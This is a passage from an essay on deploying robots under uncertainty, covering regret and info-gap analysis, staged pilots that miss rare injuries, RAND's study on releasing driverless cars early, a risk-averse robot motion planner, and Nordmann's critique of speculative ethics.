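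*Lab 4* (2025), a university exercise, shows how much this can matter. It adapts a 2007 analysis by Lempert and Collins of a village beside a clear lake. Development brings in money but also phosphorus, and above some unknown concentration the lake suddenly turns cloudy, sometimes for good. The villagers' best estimate puts this threshold at around 0.8. Strategy A is the best plan if they trust the estimate completely, while strategy G allows very little pollution at first and increases it slowly. The exercise simulated both over 100 years:

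| True threshold | Payoff of strategy A | Payoff of strategy G | Decision regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 15.2 | 7.3 | 8.0 for choosing G |
| 0.3 | −310.8 | −17.4 | 293.4 for choosing A |

If these were the only two possibilities, the villagers should choose A only if they were at least 97% sure that the higher threshold was correct. Their estimate makes a threshold of 0.3 extremely unlikely, but a 3% chance that the estimate is badly wrong would be enough to change the decision.

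The villagers learn about the threshold as they go, but under strategy A, if the threshold is low, they cut pollution sharply only after the lake has turned cloudy. The cloudy lake is a trap in the sense used for robots, and the villagers enter it by exploring.

The numbers in the exercise are approximate because its author could not completely reproduce the original results and had to read strategy G's settings off a graph. The conclusion hardly depends on their exact values, since the larger regret is more than 30 times the smaller one.

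Ben-Haim and Cogan, in *Paradox of Optimal Learning*, use a related approach called *info-gap decision theory*. The decision-maker sets a result that would be good enough, then looks for the option that would still achieve it under the largest error in the estimates. Suppose the robot company's best estimate of *p* is 10%, and it needs an expected payoff of at least 1. At 10%, the exploring robot has the higher expected payoff, 7 against 3.4. But it meets the requirement only if *p* is at most 30%, while the frozen robot meets it up to 50%. A company that distrusts its estimate therefore has a good reason to choose the frozen robot. If the company needed a payoff of 5, however, the frozen robot could not deliver it at any value of *p*, so distrusting the estimate would be no reason to choose it.

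### A pilot, and the harms it misses

The company could also find out which world it is in. Suppose it releases 1% of the exploring robots, and this *pilot* reveals the answer. In the forgiving world it then releases the rest and earns 10. In the fragile world it withdraws the robots, having suffered 1% of the full loss, or −0.2. At even odds, the expected payoff is

0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × (−0.2) = 4.9

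compared with 1 for the frozen robot and −5 for releasing every exploring robot at once. The pilot's largest regret is only 0.2, and its worst payoff is almost as good as waiting. On these figures it is an excellent choice, which is the main argument for scaling up in stages.

But the calculation assumes that the pilot always reveals a fragile world. Let *m* be the probability that it misses the danger and the company goes on to release every robot. The expected payoff becomes

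4.9 − 9.9*m*

This falls below the frozen robot's payoff of 1 once *m* exceeds about 39%.

Rare injuries can easily make *m* that high. Suppose that in the fragile world exploring robots seriously injure someone once in 100,000 hours, and that the full fleet has 10,000 robots working three hours a day. A month's pilot with 100 robots gives 9,000 hours, so the chance of an injury during it is only about 9%. With *m* at 91%, the pilot's expected payoff is about −4.1, nearly as bad as having no pilot. In the first month after full release, the fleet would seriously injure about nine people.

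A month without injuries is only weak evidence that the company is in the forgiving world. If the two worlds were equally likely beforehand, and such injuries never happen in the forgiving one, a clean month lowers the probability of the fragile world only from 50% to 48%. At 48%, the company should release the frozen robot, according to the thresholds above. It would need about a year without an injury to lower the probability to 25%, where exploring becomes the better choice.

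The company can work this out only because the example supplies the injury rate. Ben-Haim and Cogan use a newly discovered cave to illustrate the general problem. Explorers need to carry enough food to measure the cave's depth, but how much they need depends on that depth. Similarly, how long a pilot should last depends on the injury rate it is supposed to discover. Ben-Haim and Cogan conclude that people usually can't optimise this kind of learning in advance. The company can instead decide which injury rate would be unacceptable and make the pilot long enough to detect it.

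Even a very long pilot would miss some harms, because they appear only at scale. For example, care homes might dismiss their night staff if ten thousand robots were deployed, but they won't do so with a hundred.

### RAND's case for releasing driverless cars early

The pilot uses early release to gain information. Early release can also make the machines safer, if they improve with use. RAND's *The Enemy of Good*, a 2017 study by Nidhi Kalra and David Groves, examined this possibility for driverless cars by comparing two policies. One allows sales once the cars are 10% safer than the average human driver, and the other waits until they are 75% or 90% safer.

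*RAND Model of Automated Vehicle Safety (MAVS)* (Kalra and Groves, 2017) describes a model that estimates the number of deaths each year with and without driverless cars. Kalra and Groves stress that the model does not predict how quickly driverless cars will spread or improve, so users supply those figures. Users also specify how much people would drive without driverless cars, how the safety of ordinary cars will change, how driverless cars will affect the demand for travel, and whether owners can upgrade older driverless cars.

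Kalra and Groves ran 500 scenarios. RAND's *Why Waiting for Perfect Autonomous Vehicles May Cost Lives* (2017) sets out two of them:

| | Early release | Late release |
|---|---|---|
| Cars go on sale | 2020 | 2040 |
| Safety at launch | 10% better than the average driver | nearly perfect |
| Driverless cars cover 80% of miles | 2060 | 2070 |
| Lives saved by 2070 | 1.1 million | 580,000 |

In the early-release scenario, the cars become about 90% safer than human drivers by 2035. That is only five years before the nearly perfect cars arrive in the other scenario, so much of the 520,000-life difference must come from the time people take to replace their old cars rather than from faster learning.

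Early release saved more lives in the short term in most of the 500 scenarios. In the long term, waiting never resulted in fewer deaths. The two policies led to about the same number of deaths only if the cars improved rapidly without widespread use. Kalra and Groves considered that implausible, because the cars' software learns largely from miles on the road.

All 500 scenarios came from one model, so their agreement, though impressive, doesn't account for anything the model omits. Kalra gave public anger as an example. A major backlash after a crash could stop the whole industry and lead to the most deaths of all, so she thought the right standard was probably between slightly better than average and nearly perfect. RAND's earlier commentary *With Driverless Cars, How Safe Is Safe Enough?* (2016) raised a different worry, that manufacturers might make their cars only as safe as the rules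 require.

Russ Martin of the Governors Highway Safety Association, quoted by Medical Xpress (2017), called the analysis "deeply speculative" and noted that experts still had no agreed way to compare driverless cars with human drivers. Without one, nobody can tell when a car has become 10% safer. Kalra's spouse was president of Nuro, a robotics start-up, and had worked on Google's driverless cars. RAND disclosed this and said that neither the spouse nor the companies had influenced the study.

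Nine years later, the study's assumptions have a mixed record. Consumers could not buy a driverless car in 2020, and companies introduced them as taxis instead. Waymo achieved its good record on serious injuries by driving only about 0.004% of the distance Americans drive in a year. This suggests that cars can become very safe without widespread use, which Kalra and Groves thought implausible, though it is not yet clear whether the cars also cause fewer deaths. The evidence weakens the argument that cars must go on general sale in order to improve, but not the argument that people die while safer cars are unavailable. There was a backlash, but it was limited. Cruise closed its service after one terrible crash, while Waymo kept growing.

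The case for early release is weaker for home robots than for self-driving cars. A car that is 10% safer than a human driver prevents deaths from its first day, because human drivers kill tens of thousands of Americans a year. A robot that carries tea mostly replaces a person who does it safely, or replaces no one. The cars in RAND's scenarios also improve by driving and don't have to try manoeuvres that might be dangerous. At most, the study supports releasing a robot whose behaviour changes only when the company updates it centrally, not one that explores around people.

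### A planner that imagines bad futures

Robots can use conditional scenarios too, several times a second. Han and Zhu (2026), in *RCSP*, describe a planner for a wheeled robot among moving obstacles. They wanted to prevent a mistake that a simple safety filter may catch too late, in which the robot enters a gap that is clear now but will soon close. The planner works as follows:

1. It keeps a short list of guesses about how each obstacle moves, such as standing still, moving at a constant speed, giving way or pushing ahead. Guesses that predicted the latest observations well gain weight.
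2. It draws a number of possible futures from these guesses.
3. It simulates each available command in every future, and records the robot's progress *R* and risk *G*.
4. It chooses the command with the highest score and passes it to a safety filter, which can replace it.

The score is

*J* = average *R* − λ × (average *G* over the worst fraction α of futures)

The second average is the conditional value at risk used earlier to limit cost, and λ sets how much it counts.

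Suppose the tea robot draws 100 futures, α is 10% and λ is 0.5. Going forward earns 10 points of progress, waiting earns 0, and a collision has a risk of 40. At a doorway, the robot collides with the woman in 10 of the 100 futures. In the hall, it collides in only one, perhaps because of a faulty reading.

| Going forward | Score using average risk | Score using the worst 10% | Score using the single worst future |
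|---|---|---|---|
| Through the doorway | 8 | −10 | −10 |
| Along the hall | 9.8 | 8 | −10 |

A robot that used average risk would go through the doorway despite a 10% chance of hitting her. One that considered only the worst future would refuse to move in either place. Under Han and Zhu's rule, the robot waits at the doorway but continues along the hall. That seems sensible, although it means accepting a 1% chance of a collision in the hall if the reading was correct.

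In 60 simulated trials in narrow passages, the full planner always reached its goal without a collision. A version that never adjusted the weights on its guesses also succeeded every time. A version that used average risk collided once, so these trials barely distinguish that rule from the full planner's. Without the safety filter, the planner reached the goal in only 18% of trials and collided in 47%.

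The planner did less well on the public benchmark DynaBARN, where it succeeded in 80% of trials, compared with 97% and 93% for two established planners. It was also slow, taking about 0.54 seconds for each decision in the narrow passages, during which a person walking at 1 m/s would move more than half a metre. Han and Zhu tested the planner only in simulation and present it as an addition to existing systems.

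Their mathematical results apply only within the planner's model of how obstacles move. If none of its guesses allows the woman to stumble, she won't stumble in any of the 100 futures, so looking at the worst 10% won't reveal that risk.

### When "if" slides into "then"

People can come to believe in the futures they imagine, unlike a robot's planner, which discards its scenarios a moment after generating them. The philosopher Nordmann (2007), in *If and Then*, criticised this habit in debates about nanotechnology and human enhancement. A sentence begins with a merely possible development and ends with a consequence that seems to demand action now, and by then the reader has forgotten that the development was only a possibility.

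Nordmann gives immortality as one example. It is reasonable to say that if we could ever conquer ageing, we would have to ask whether withholding the treatment was a kind of murder. Some enthusiasts shorten this to the claim that anyone who doubts the research, however unlikely it is to succeed, is complicit in murder.

People who repeatedly hear a conditional scenario about robots could start to overlook the condition. For example, "If robots learn to lift residents safely, care homes will need fewer night staff" is a fair conditional scenario, but a manager who hears it often enough may start planning for fewer night staff before any robot has safely lifted a resident.

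Nordmann also objects that ethical concern is limited, so concern about implausible futures leaves less for present problems. Nordmann and Rip (2009), in *Mind the gap revisited*, give the example of brain implants. Ethicists were discussing devices that might one day read thoughts much more than deep-brain stimulation, which could already alter patients' moods and even personalities.

Defenders of speculation often reply that an unlikely scenario may still deserve attention if it would be bad enough. For example, a one in 1,000 chance of 10,000 injuries means ten expected injuries, the same number as if ten were certain. They add that raising a concern that proves irrelevant does less harm than being unprepared. Nordmann and Rip answer that this argument ignores what else people could have done with the time. They want ethicists to check whether a prediction is plausible before working out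 its consequences.

This is good advice, but checks on plausibility can fail too. In 2006 the philosopher Nick Bostrom argued that people should consider the possibility of human-level artificial intelligence within 50 years because nobody could be sure it would not happen, and Nordmann criticised him for this. Twenty years later, that possibility looks well worth having considered. Bostrom's reasoning was still incomplete, since something that can't be ruled out may still be very unlikely. The same warning applies to the even odds in the pilot example, which were chosen to keep the calculation simple and were not based on any evidence about robots.

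Nordmann still accepts thought experiments that help people understand their values, provided nobody mistakes them for foresight. Nordmann also accepts reasonable extrapolations, such as those about global warming, where people first checked that the trend was real. Most scenarios about tea robots pass that test, because companies are already selling humanoids for homes and boiling tea is known to burn. Scenarios in which robots have replaced most human carers need much more support.

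Planners can avoid assuming that a scenario's condition has been met by writing down, next to each scenario, what evidence there is for the condition and what they will not do until it is met. A care home could resolve, for instance, to keep its full night staff until robots have lifted residents under supervision for a set number of nights without an injury. The manager would then have to check the robots' record before dismissing anyone.
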